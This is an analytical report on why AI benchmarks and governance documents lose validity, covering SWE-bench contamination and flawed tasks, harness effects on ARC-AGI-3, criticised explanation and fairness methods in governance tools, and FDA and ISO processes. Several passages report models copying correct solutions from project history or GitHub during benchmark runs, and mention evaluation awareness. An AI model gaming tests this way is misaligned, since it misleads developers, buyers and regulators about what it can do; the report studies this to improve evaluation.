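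Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best score had risen in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so memorization may not explain the whole rise. But with an error of that size, readers can't tell from the scores how much, if at all, the models improved.

The two kinds of error can also partly cancel out. GPT-5.2 scored 80% at its launch, according to AINews' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 to boost professional productivity and agentic work*. That is 400 of the 500 tasks. If the 31 suspicious solutions are among those 400, and all 31 belong to the 82 flawed tasks, the model solved 369 of the 418 remaining tasks, or 88%. In that case, the published score understated the model's performance on fair tasks, even though it included answers the model should not have known. The 88% could itself be too high, because the model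 may have remembered solutions to some of the fair tasks as well.

To look for contamination directly, OpenAI ran recall probes on GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the answer and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details of it. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. When it rated contamination as strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the fix word for word. Opus reproduced a comment from the original code verbatim, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of a task description.

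All three models had evidently seen some of the benchmark during training. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so the probes do not show how much of any score came from memory. A negative result would also prove little, because a model that cannot recite a fix may still do better for having seen it.

Another probe hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Nothing in the question determines the wording of a wrong option, so an exact match points to memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this probe to three recent models, which succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) compares a model's answers to one task across separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution comes out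 the same each time and a reasoned one varies. A simple bug with one obvious fix would also produce identical answers, so they are weak evidence of memorisation on easy tasks. The same paper cites an experiment in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from elsewhere. The second figure shows how much a model can get right without having seen the benchmark, so a recall rate published without such a baseline exaggerates contamination.

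A probe can show that a model saw a task, but a developer or regulator needs to know how much the score depends on it. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the suspect tasks and recalculated the scores of the top ten entries on the Verified leaderboard. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would turn 75% into about 66%. All ten lost more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but less than 10% on tasks that would take under an hour. Memory therefore seems to help most on the hard tasks, which are the ones people cite as evidence of advanced ability. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, the largest loss was 55.9%.

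The effect is smaller in *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark on designing algorithms for large optimisation problems that takes its tasks from published papers. *FrontierOR* gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to describe the problem and the method. It then dropped every task that any model appeared to remember, which left 74 of 180. Scores moved by at most 8.3 percentage points, and some mid-ranked models changed places, but the leaders in solution quality stayed the same.

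The most direct check is a new test with tasks of the same kind that did not exist when the developer trained the model. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that the model had learned about old vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell to 39.0% on this version, and that the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

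Contamination may not account for the whole drop, because recent vulnerabilities could be harder to exploit, and the company did not show that the two sets were equally difficult. Whatever the cause, a reader who saw only the 100% score would overestimate how reliably Astra can exploit new vulnerabilities. The original set was also becoming less useful for distinguishing Astra from its predecessor. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as its predecessor on that set and seven times as high on the fresh one. However, fresh tasks do not help against evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

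### The replacement fails too

OpenAI ran its recall probes on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro before recommending Pro in February 2026. It found fewer and milder cases of recall in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI's post did not describe any audit of Pro's tasks, although faulty tasks were one of its two arguments against Verified.

The data company Scale AI created Pro, whose 731 public tasks call for longer changes than Verified's. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In mid-June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents because, as The Decoder reported, some models had copied the correct solution from a project's stored history of changes. Cheating like this during the test inflates the score just as contaminated training data does.

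The audit behind OpenAI's withdrawal on 8 July began with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's own estimate is about 30%. According to The Decoder, the instructions for one task from a library catalogue project specified a single space in the output, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

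This time the audit also found tests that were too lenient. The agents judged this the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. If models failed every task that was broken in some other way, the best possible score would be about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers', but the best actual score was 80.3%. A model can sometimes pass a broken task by guessing what a strict test requires. Recall or copying would also explain how models passed such tasks.

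*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that one leading model had copied solutions verbatim from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 would add nearly 16 percentage points to a score on a 731-task benchmark.

The team checked the whole benchmark, discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, together 66% of the set. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because it includes many small changes to the grading files. When the team corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone. Twenty-three engineers spent a total of 404 hours reviewing flagged tasks.

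The repairs showed that faulty scoring had been hiding the benchmark's saturation. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, all but four. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. Before the repairs, none of the five systems Dan and colleagues tested had solved a task about listing the applications on a Mac. Its instructions did not tell the model to drop the ".app" ending from names. All five systems solved the task once that instruction was added.

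### Who went on reporting the scores

Some developers continued to publish Verified scores after February. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported scores on Verified, Pro and a multilingual version, with a footnote stating that its memorisation checks had flagged some of the problems in all three. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it reported a score on Pro, which it still recommended at the time, and also noted evidence of memorisation.

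The table adds four release documents published on or after the day of the July withdrawal. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published two of them, *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) and *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). The Anthropic entry uses the results on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the date from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

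| Date (2026) | Release | Verified or Pro in the published results |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | both, with a footnote |
| April | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Pro, with a footnote |
| 8 July | Cognition, SWE-1.7 | neither, but the multilingual version |
| September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | neither |
| 9 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | neither |
| 24 November | Cognition, SWE-2.1 | neither |

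None of the three releases after the July withdrawal included the benchmark in its headline results, and neither did the one on the same day. This is too little evidence to estimate how common the omission is across the industry, because it covers only three American companies, and Anthropic refers readers to a longer system card that may contain more scores. The pattern does suggest that leading developers can drop a benchmark from their headline results within months without being required to. They have a strong motive to do so once a benchmark saturates, because it no longer makes a new model look better than the last one.

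The scores last longer outside launch announcements. Epoch AI labels Verified "Flawed" but still runs it, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has tracked progress on Pro in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Ganhotra says Verified scores appear regularly in sales decks and executive briefings. A buyer who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales deck doesn't see the audit or the footnote. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that external benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model.

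### Saturation and the case of ARC-AGI-3

Saturation seems the easiest kind of expiry to detect because it shows in the scores. OpenAI's September results still include ARC-AGI-1, an early test of abstract puzzles, on which all five models listed scored either 97.5% or 98.5%. Those scores are too close to help anyone choose between the models. The newest test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to classify because its scores depend heavily on how the tester connects the model to the test.

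ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, remember what it has tried and plan. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI was calling the test saturated.

To take such a test, a model needs a harness, the surrounding software that shows it the state of the environment, passes on its moves and determines what it can carry over from earlier steps. The foundation has a standard harness, in which the model keeps whatever notes it chooses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. OpenAI got its 99.9% with its own harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes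 the difference to the harness. OpenAI says its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use and does not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

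On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points. A table that put Astra's 100%, which depended on a special setup, next to Fable's 79% would reverse the order. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figures for Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal (2026) also notes the special setup in *ARC Prize 2026*.

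The standard harness is better for comparing models because it tests them all under the same conditions. Safety decisions depend on what a model can do, so the higher score is more relevant to them, since users can have the better harness too. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated as a test of what OpenAI's best system can achieve, but it still separates models on the standard harness. If a document cites the score without naming the harness, readers cannot tell which claim it supports.

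The harness does not always matter this much. Dan and colleagues tested three models on their repaired version of Pro, each under three harnesses. The best and worst results were less than two points apart for two of the models and 7.5 points apart for the third. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for each benchmark and model.

### Comparison with earlier models

The best argument for continuing to report an old benchmark is that it allows comparison with earlier models. A new benchmark has no past results, and running dozens of old models on it is expensive, or impossible if the developer has withdrawn them. A flawed measure can still show change as long as its error stays the same, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight.

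Faulty tests come fairly close to meeting that condition. The 82 flawed tasks in Verified were the same for every model, so they lowered all scores similarly until the best models approached the ceiling. Contamination does not meet the condition, because a model trained before August 2024 could not have seen discussions of the 500 tasks as a set, while later models may have seen the tasks, the fixes and much commentary on both. The error therefore tends to grow over time and looks like progress. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Contamination does the most damage to comparisons over time, which are the main reason people want to keep the benchmark.

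Comparisons between models of the same period are more reliable. Seven of the ten leading Verified entries in *BenchChecker* used models from the Claude 4 family, and removing the contaminated tasks lowered their scores by similar amounts, between 8% and 11%. The leaders in *FrontierOR* also kept their positions. But the order at the top of Artificial Analysis's index changed when the firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 expert-checked problems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's with Opus 4.8. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE uses private code and gives shorter instructions, so contamination is only one possible reason for the change.

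Scores collected over a long period are also comparable only if the test setup stays constant, which it rarely does. GPT-5's published result on Verified used 477 of the 500 tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's used 489. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and limits on how much text a model could process, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who combined the old and new scores would have seen an apparent jump in ability that came from the upgrade. Epoch AI reran key models, and its default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

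Removing the bad tasks would preserve more of the benchmark's history than abandoning it. Anyone with a record of which tasks an old model solved could recalculate its score without running it again. That requires a public list of the bad tasks, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to number benchmark versions and release all grades. Their repair removes faulty tasks and blocks copying during the test, but they acknowledge that it cannot undo memorisation, because the original fixes were public before developers trained the models.

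They also defend keeping a benchmark that the best models have saturated. The 11 systems they tested scored 87.2% to 99.4% on the full set and 52.9% to 98.0% on its 51 hardest tasks, so it can still help a buyer choose between cheaper models. It can also catch product faults, because a coding tool's maker has reason to investigate if the tool fails a task that every recent system solves. Contamination only makes such a failure more surprising. A company could therefore keep an old benchmark in its files to check software updates, but would need new tasks to support claims about the tool's capability.

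## What audits of governance tools and submissions have found

Leading AI developers dropped SWE-bench from their headline results within months of learning that it was broken. Government guidance, assessment templates and regulatory filings get less scrutiny, and checking them means reading long documents one by one. In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, reviewed 18 tools that governments and international bodies offer for assessing AI systems and found criticised methods in seven. Most of the seven only mention the methods, and the group documented no case of a tool requiring one.

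### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, reviewed what they call AI governance tools: guidance, questionnaires, scoring schemes and software that help organisations apply principles such as fairness to AI systems. Most of these tools are guidance or templates, so a method named in one can end up in many firms' files.

Nobody knows how many AI governance tools exist, so Kaye and Dixon could not draw a random sample. They collected more than 30 tools and related documents from 13 countries and several international organisations, and finished their research on 31 October 2023. They kept the 18 that fully met their definition, which required a tool to map, measure or manage an AI system's risks in a way that puts the principles of trustworthy AI into practice. The tools they reviewed range from self-scoring questionnaires to testing software from Singapore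 and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Appendix C of the report gives the criteria for deciding that a tool contained a faulty method. The methods were SHAP, LIME, and fairness measures based on the four-fifths rule, a ratio used in US hiring. A tool counted if it named SHAP, LIME, or Shapley values, the formula behind SHAP. It also counted if it named the four-fifths rule, the rule's 80% threshold, or one of three software packages that build on the rule: Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. A single occurrence was enough, whether the tool mentioned, recommended or incorporated the method.

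Seven of the 18 tools (38.9%) met these criteria. Kaye and Dixon report this share as "more than 38%". The last column of the table summarises how they describe each tool's treatment of the methods.

| Publisher of the tool | Criticised methods | How they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's public procurement office | LIME | Bidding terms mention it as a possible explanation tool |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Shapley values | Handbook describes them as a method for neural networks and includes them in a workbook |
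| NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank | SHAP, LIME | Policy paper mentions them in connection with explainability |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | Guidance mentions all five, with a warning about SHAP and LIME |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | SHAP, AI Fairness 360 | AI Verify software runs SHAP; its 2022 pilot package included both |
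| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | AI Fairness 360 | Framework mentions it as an example of guidance to consider |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 15 entries using various methods | Online catalogue lists them |

Going by these descriptions, five of the seven tools only mention the methods. The Inter-American Development Bank comes close to recommending one, because a workbook shows readers how to use Shapley values. AI Verify is harder to classify because it is software, and a firm that runs its explanation plug-in gets SHAP scores whether or not anyone has recommended SHAP for its model. Counting only these two tools lowers the share from 39% to 11%.

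Counting mentions of a method can hide what a document says about it. One document from the Monetary Authority of Singapore suggests SHAP or LIME as possible methods but cautions that "these and other explainability techniques may themselves introduce bias". A bank that read this would be better informed than one whose guidance never mentioned either method. Under Chile's rules for buying AI, the public body chooses suitable fairness metrics instead of leaving the choice to the vendor. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye singled out Chile's approach as a model. Chile is still one of the seven because the bidding terms mention LIME.

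People tend to drop the distinction between mentioning and using a method when they retell the finding. Kaye told Hendrix that 38% of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", though she later explained that the figure covers tools that mention SHAP or LIME. Andrews wrote in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws". A brief reference to SHAP in an Indian policy paper is hardly a critical flaw. Whether it is a flaw at all depends on the paper's description of what SHAP can show, since developers can still use SHAP to look for bugs.

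The report also contains a counting error. Its main text refers to six tools "from national governments" that mention SHAP or LIME, and Andrews repeated this. Appendix C lists six such tools, but only four come from national governments: one from Chile, one from India, and two from Singapore. The other two come from the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD.

The 38% is also an uncertain estimate for governance tools in general. Even if the 18 tools were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 61%. The other 11 tools did not necessarily choose better methods, since some governance tools consist of general principles or questions and name no methods. The share among tools detailed enough to name methods could therefore be higher.

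### The OECD catalogue

The OECD runs an online Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, which Kaye and Dixon counted as one of their 18 tools. Their main findings report that at least 12 of the catalogue's entries involve criticised measures, while Appendix C and Andrews both give 15. The higher figure adds three fairness packages to the 12 entries related to SHAP, LIME or Shapley values.

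Those 12 entries represent fewer than 12 separate cases of the problem. SHAP and LIME each appear twice under slightly different names. Two others, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley, use Shapley's formula to score training examples by how much they help a model learn. They are not meant to show which inputs drove a decision, so the research on feature attribution does not discredit them. They may have other weaknesses, but those would need separate tests.

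Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation knew about the concerns and agreed with them. She said it could not vet every tool in the catalogue, and that it neither endorsed nor recommended any of them. The organisation was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. Dixon, who helped create the catalogue, thought the problems with governance tools could be fixed with "even a moderate amount of time and attention".

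Perset's defence is correct, because listing a method is not the same as recommending it, but people come to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI to find something they can use, and many will assume that someone has checked the entries. A warning on the entry for SHAP, with a link to the relevant research, would help them choose, whereas a disclaimer on the whole catalogue does not. A way to report problems could lead to such warnings if someone at the OECD reads the reports and acts on them.

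### The four-fifths rule in hiring

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer that wants to apply it first works out each group's selection rate, the share of applicants from that group who were successful. It then compares each rate with the highest one:

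ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the hiring procedure disadvantages the group, whether or not anyone intended it.

This is a rule of thumb in the guidelines. Kaye and Dixon explain that federal enforcement agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller difference can also count and a larger one may not. In June 2023 the chair of the EEOC called the rule "a check" that investigators use at the start of a case, and warned employers against relying on it alone. The Justice Department also cautions in a manual that the rule does not suit every kind of disparity, even in employment.

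An example shows why the caveats are needed. If ten men and ten women apply for eight jobs and the employer hires five men and three women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. The ratio is 0.6, so the employer fails the test.

Now suppose the employer had instead drawn the eight names from a hat. It would pass only if exactly four men and four women came out, because even the next most balanced result, five and three, gives a ratio of 0.6. The probability of an even split is

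C(10,4) × C(10,4) / C(20,8) = 44,100 / 125,970 ≈ 0.35

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A perfectly fair draw would therefore fail the four-fifths test about 65% of the time. The employer's result of five and three may still reflect discrimination, but the ratio is almost no evidence of it.

At a much larger company, 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the company selects 50% of the men and 41% of the women. The ratio is 0.82, so the company passes. If men and women had the same chance of selection, the standard error of the gap between their rates, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce, would be

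√(0.455 × 0.545 × (1/10,000 + 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. Here 0.455 is the selection rate for all applicants together, and 0.545 is the rejection rate. The actual gap of nine points is almost 13 times as large, and chance would practically never produce it. At the men's rate, the company would have selected 900 more women.

Replacing the ratio with a test of statistical significance would create the opposite problem. With 10,000 people in each group, the test would flag a difference between 50% and 48%, which most people would consider small. A significance test shows whether chance could explain a gap, and the ratio roughly measures its size. An investigator needs both, along with information about the job and the applicants. The 1978 guidelines allow for that judgment, which is missing from a program that only compares a ratio with 0.8.

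### From a legal rule of thumb to software

Kaye and Dixon traced how the 80% threshold entered the three software packages. A 2015 paper used the threshold to define a measure of disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of disadvantage, for algorithms. BlackBoxAuditing bases its procedure for "repairing" data on that paper. AI Fairness 360, which IBM developed and later donated to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation, contains an algorithm called Disparate Impact Remover, whose documentation cites the same paper. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, draws on a 2018 paper that also suggests the 80% threshold.

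The three AI tools that Andrews reported as explicitly referring to the rule are these software packages. Only one of the 18 governance tools, the guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, names the rule directly. Other governance tools are linked to it only through the packages. The GAO's framework, for example, mentions AI Fairness 360. To learn about the 80% figure, a reader would have to find the Disparate Impact Remover inside that package and then look up the paper cited in its documentation.

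This makes the GAO the weakest of the seven cases. AI Fairness 360 contains several other algorithms, including adversarial debiasing, and criticism of the four-fifths rule does not apply to the whole package just because one part of it cites a paper that uses the rule. A federal agency could follow the GAO's suggestion without using the threshold, or use the threshold without knowing that it came from hiring law. Kaye and Dixon say it is unknown how many users of such software know the rule's background.

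Some uses of the four-fifths rule stay within its original setting, US hiring. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2019 study of 18 companies that sell algorithmic tests for job applicants, three of which explicitly mentioned the rule. These companies may have relied on it too heavily. Kaye and Dixon call uses outside US hiring "off-label", by analogy with doctors who prescribe a drug for a condition it was not approved to treat.

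Outside hiring, it may be unclear how to calculate the ratio. In hiring, people agree that being selected is the good outcome, but a bank that screens transactions for fraud would have to choose what "selected" means. The bank might flag 2% of customers in one group and 4% in another. If "selected" means that the bank left the customer alone, the rates are 98% and 96%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.98, which passes easily. If it means that the bank flagged the customer, the ratio is 0.5, and the same system fails badly. The bank could choose the definition that makes its system look fair.

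The result also depends on how the software groups people. Suppose a lender gets 100 applications each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and approves 60, 40, 40 and 60 of them. It has approved half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so the ratio is 1 for both race and sex. Yet it approved Black women at only two-thirds the rate of Black men. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. It can also happen in hiring, but an investigator there can decide which groups to compare, while software checks only the groups someone has specified.

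The four-fifths rule may soon lose its place in US guidance too. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, apparently the ones that contain the rule. Withdrawal would not show that the rule is scientifically wrong, since an agency can drop guidance for political or legal reasons. Software packages that compare a ratio with 0.8 would also continue to do so, even though the guidelines that justified the number had been withdrawn.

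### What cleared medical devices show doctors

Public records on medical devices show more directly what regulators receive. In the United States, companies need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that helps doctors interpret medical images. Most apply through the 510(k) procedure, in which they compare their device with one already on the market. The FDA then publishes a summary of the submission.

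In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2023) used these summaries and those from two other FDA procedures to find out what such products show their users. They identified 140 authorisations between January 2016 and October 2023, which covered 104 products because some were for new versions of the same product. Two researchers checked each product and consulted the manufacturer's online documentation in the few cases where the summary was ambiguous.

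The products most often gave no explanation, largely because 59% of them are triage devices, which move suspicious scans up the doctor's queue without marking where the problem is. Marking a location, for example with a box or heat map, was by far the most common form of explanation. Five products described a finding in words such as "round", five gave measurements, and one showed similar images from its training data. None offered a counterfactual, a slightly altered image that would have changed the model's prediction.

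These figures do not show how many devices use saliency maps, because McNamara and colleagues put boxes and heat maps in the same category. The research on saliency maps does not discredit a box drawn by a model trained specifically to find lesions, because that box is a prediction that developers can check against radiologists' markings.

The study also gives little evidence that companies win authorisation with a heat map. McNamara and colleagues note that the core study the FDA requires for triage devices tests how well the software performs on its own. A company can therefore get such a device authorised without explaining any individual result. The other types of device might be different, but the study counted what products display and did not examine what evidence persuaded the FDA.

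The public summaries cannot settle that question either. McNamara and colleagues could record each product's intended use, inputs, outputs and type of algorithm from them, but the FDA does not publish the full submissions, which contain trade secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot routinely check whether a manufacturer tested that its heat map depends on the model, or whether an FDA reviewer asked for such a test. They also cannot tell whether the company presented the map as evidence that the model works or only as a display feature. A map presented as evidence could be a discredited method in a compliance document, while the main concern with a display feature is whether it misleads doctors.

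### What the FDA asks manufacturers to submit

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance issued on 7 January, contains proposed advice to manufacturers. The draft is not binding, and according to it, "should" in FDA guidance means suggested or recommended, but not required. A manufacturer may take a different approach if it satisfies the underlying laws and regulations.

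In the section on describing the device, the FDA says manufacturers should describe every part that users can adjust, such as overlays and heat maps that a doctor can switch on or off. They should also explain who makes these choices, how users can tell which settings are active, and how the settings might affect users' decisions. In the section on labelling, which covers the instructions and other information for users, the FDA asks them to explain any extra metrics or visualisations that "add context to the model output".

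These passages of the draft recommend that manufacturers describe any heat map in their device and tell the FDA how it might influence a doctor, but they do not recommend including one. An honest answer would have to address the possibility that a doctor trusts a wrong diagnosis because the bright area falls on a plausible part of the lung.

Describing a heat map is different from testing it. The draft uses the definition of validation in US device regulations, which is objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements for a specific intended use. If a manufacturer intends its heat map to help doctors find a lesion, it could meet that definition by showing that doctors find more lesions with the map than without it. The map might pass that test even if it reveals little about how the model reached its diagnosis. If the manufacturer instead claims that the map shows the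 model's reasoning, it would need different evidence, such as a demonstration that covering the highlighted area changes the diagnosis.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had earlier put the final version on its B-list of priorities, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, and gave the public until 30 November to comment on its priorities. Until the agency publishes the final version, manufacturers have only the draft to work from, and it is not known whether the passages on heat maps will stay in.

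### Research papers that call a model explainable

Compliance staff and engineers often learn about methods from published applications, so it matters whether researchers check the explanations they publish. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, wanted to know how many papers had tested their explanations. They looked for papers that applied an AI model to a practical problem, used a method such as SHAP or LIME, and called the model explainable or interpretable.

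Their search covered papers from January 2016 to December 2022 and found 487. They kept only the 286 that were free to read, and could download 281 of them. Mainali then read the papers and excluded 94, including surveys, tutorials and papers that never used an explanation method, which left 187. A paper counted as having evaluated its explanations if it contained any scientific experiment to assess their quality, even a case study. Even by this generous definition, 152 of the 187 papers, or 81%, did not evaluate their explanations.

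| Approach in the paper | Explanations evaluated | Not evaluated | Share not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 10 | 92 | 90% |
| LIME | 3 | 14 | 82% |
| Several methods combined | 6 | 13 | 68% |
| New explanation method | 16 | 33 | 67% |

Researchers who used SHAP skipped the evaluation more often than those who proposed a method of their own. One likely reason is that peer reviewers expect evidence for a new method but accept a familiar one without it. SHAP and LIME are also free and easy to use, so a researcher can add an explanation to a paper with little work, while testing it takes an experiment. A method's popularity can then substitute for evidence that it works on the model in question. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists could not correctly describe what SHAP scores represent, and some trusted SHAP-based tools because they were popular.

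An explanation that nobody tested may still be accurate, and for a simple linear model it often will be, so the 81% is not a failure rate. Mainali and Weber also left out paywalled papers, which may have raised or lowered the share. Because they selected papers that referred to SHAP or LIME, their result is weak evidence about other kinds of explanation.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a professional librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included some form of study with people.

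Suh and colleagues' 0.7% and the 19% of papers with an evaluation in Mainali and Weber's review measure different things. Suh and colleagues counted only studies with people, so a paper that scrambled a model's weights to test a saliency map would not qualify. Their total also includes every paper that matched their keywords, many of which may never have claimed that their explanations help people. Their search terms could also have missed some human studies. The 0.7% is still good evidence that researchers seldom check whether people understand or benefit from explanations. Checking whether explanations describe the model correctly takes a different kind of test.

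The two reviews show that a compliance officer who searches the literature for a precedent will find many papers that present SHAP scores as an explanation and few that tested the scores first. An officer who copied that practice into a technical file would appear to be following established science. Neither review looked at compliance documents.

### How strong the evidence is

The table shows whether the documents covered by these studies and the FDA's draft mention, recommend or require a method. The date is when the researchers stopped collecting documents or, for the draft, when the FDA issued it.

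| Documents | Date | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| 18 governance tools | October 2023 | Five mention a criticised method, one comes close to recommending it, one runs it in software |
| Public summaries for 104 medical products | October 2023 | Some products mark locations, but the number of saliency maps is unknown |
| FDA draft guidance | January 2025 | Mentions heat maps and recommends describing them |
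| 187 research papers | December 2022 | 152 used explanations without evaluating them; no rule was involved |

None of these studies documents a rule that requires a discredited method. There is good evidence that governance tools mention such methods, though only from a small, hand-picked set of tools. The evidence that they recommend them comes from one workbook, and AI Verify is the only tool in the review shown to run a criticised method itself. Requirements could still exist in places the studies did not cover, such as contracts between companies, audit firms' internal checklists and paywalled standards. Chile's bidding terms suggest how a requirement might arise. If a winning bidder promised to explain its model with LIME and the promise became part of the contract, the bidder would be obliged to use LIME.

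The other weakness is that the reviews of governance tools and medical devices both stopped in October 2023, about three years ago, and their subjects may have changed since. Software such as AI Verify can change with every release, and the OECD can edit its catalogue at any time. The 38% therefore shows that criticised methods had entered official tools by 2023, several years after researchers began publishing evidence against them. To show that the methods persisted, someone would have to compare the current versions of the same seven tools with the 2023 versions.

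## How slowly standards are written and revised

Correcting an international standard usually takes years, because a committee has to redraft the text, circulate it and hold votes. The OECD, by contrast, can correct its online catalogue in an afternoon. Researchers can therefore discredit a method while a committee is still drafting a standard that includes it, and the method can then stay in the published text until the next revision. This delay matters most for benchmarks, which can become obsolete within months. It is a weaker excuse for including saliency maps, because research criticizing them had already been published when the main specification on explainability was only a proposal.

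### The steps in the ISO/IEC directives

A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee called SC 42 writes the two organisations' standards on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the working groups and vote on the drafts. The ISO/IEC directives prescribe these stages for an international standard:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start the project |
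| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft |
| Committee | National bodies comment on a committee draft until they broadly agree |
| Enquiry | All national members vote on a draft international standard for about three months |
| Approval | National members vote yes or no on the final draft |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard |

A standard's wording becomes hard to change well before publication. In the final vote, members can accept or reject the text, but if it passes, the committee holds their technical objections until the next revision. A researcher who discredits a method during that vote is normally too late to change that edition.

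A technical specification skips the enquiry. Committees use this type of document when a subject is still developing or when they cannot agree on a full standard. Technical reports only provide information. The directives also set different review periods:

| | International standard | Technical specification | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can contain requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
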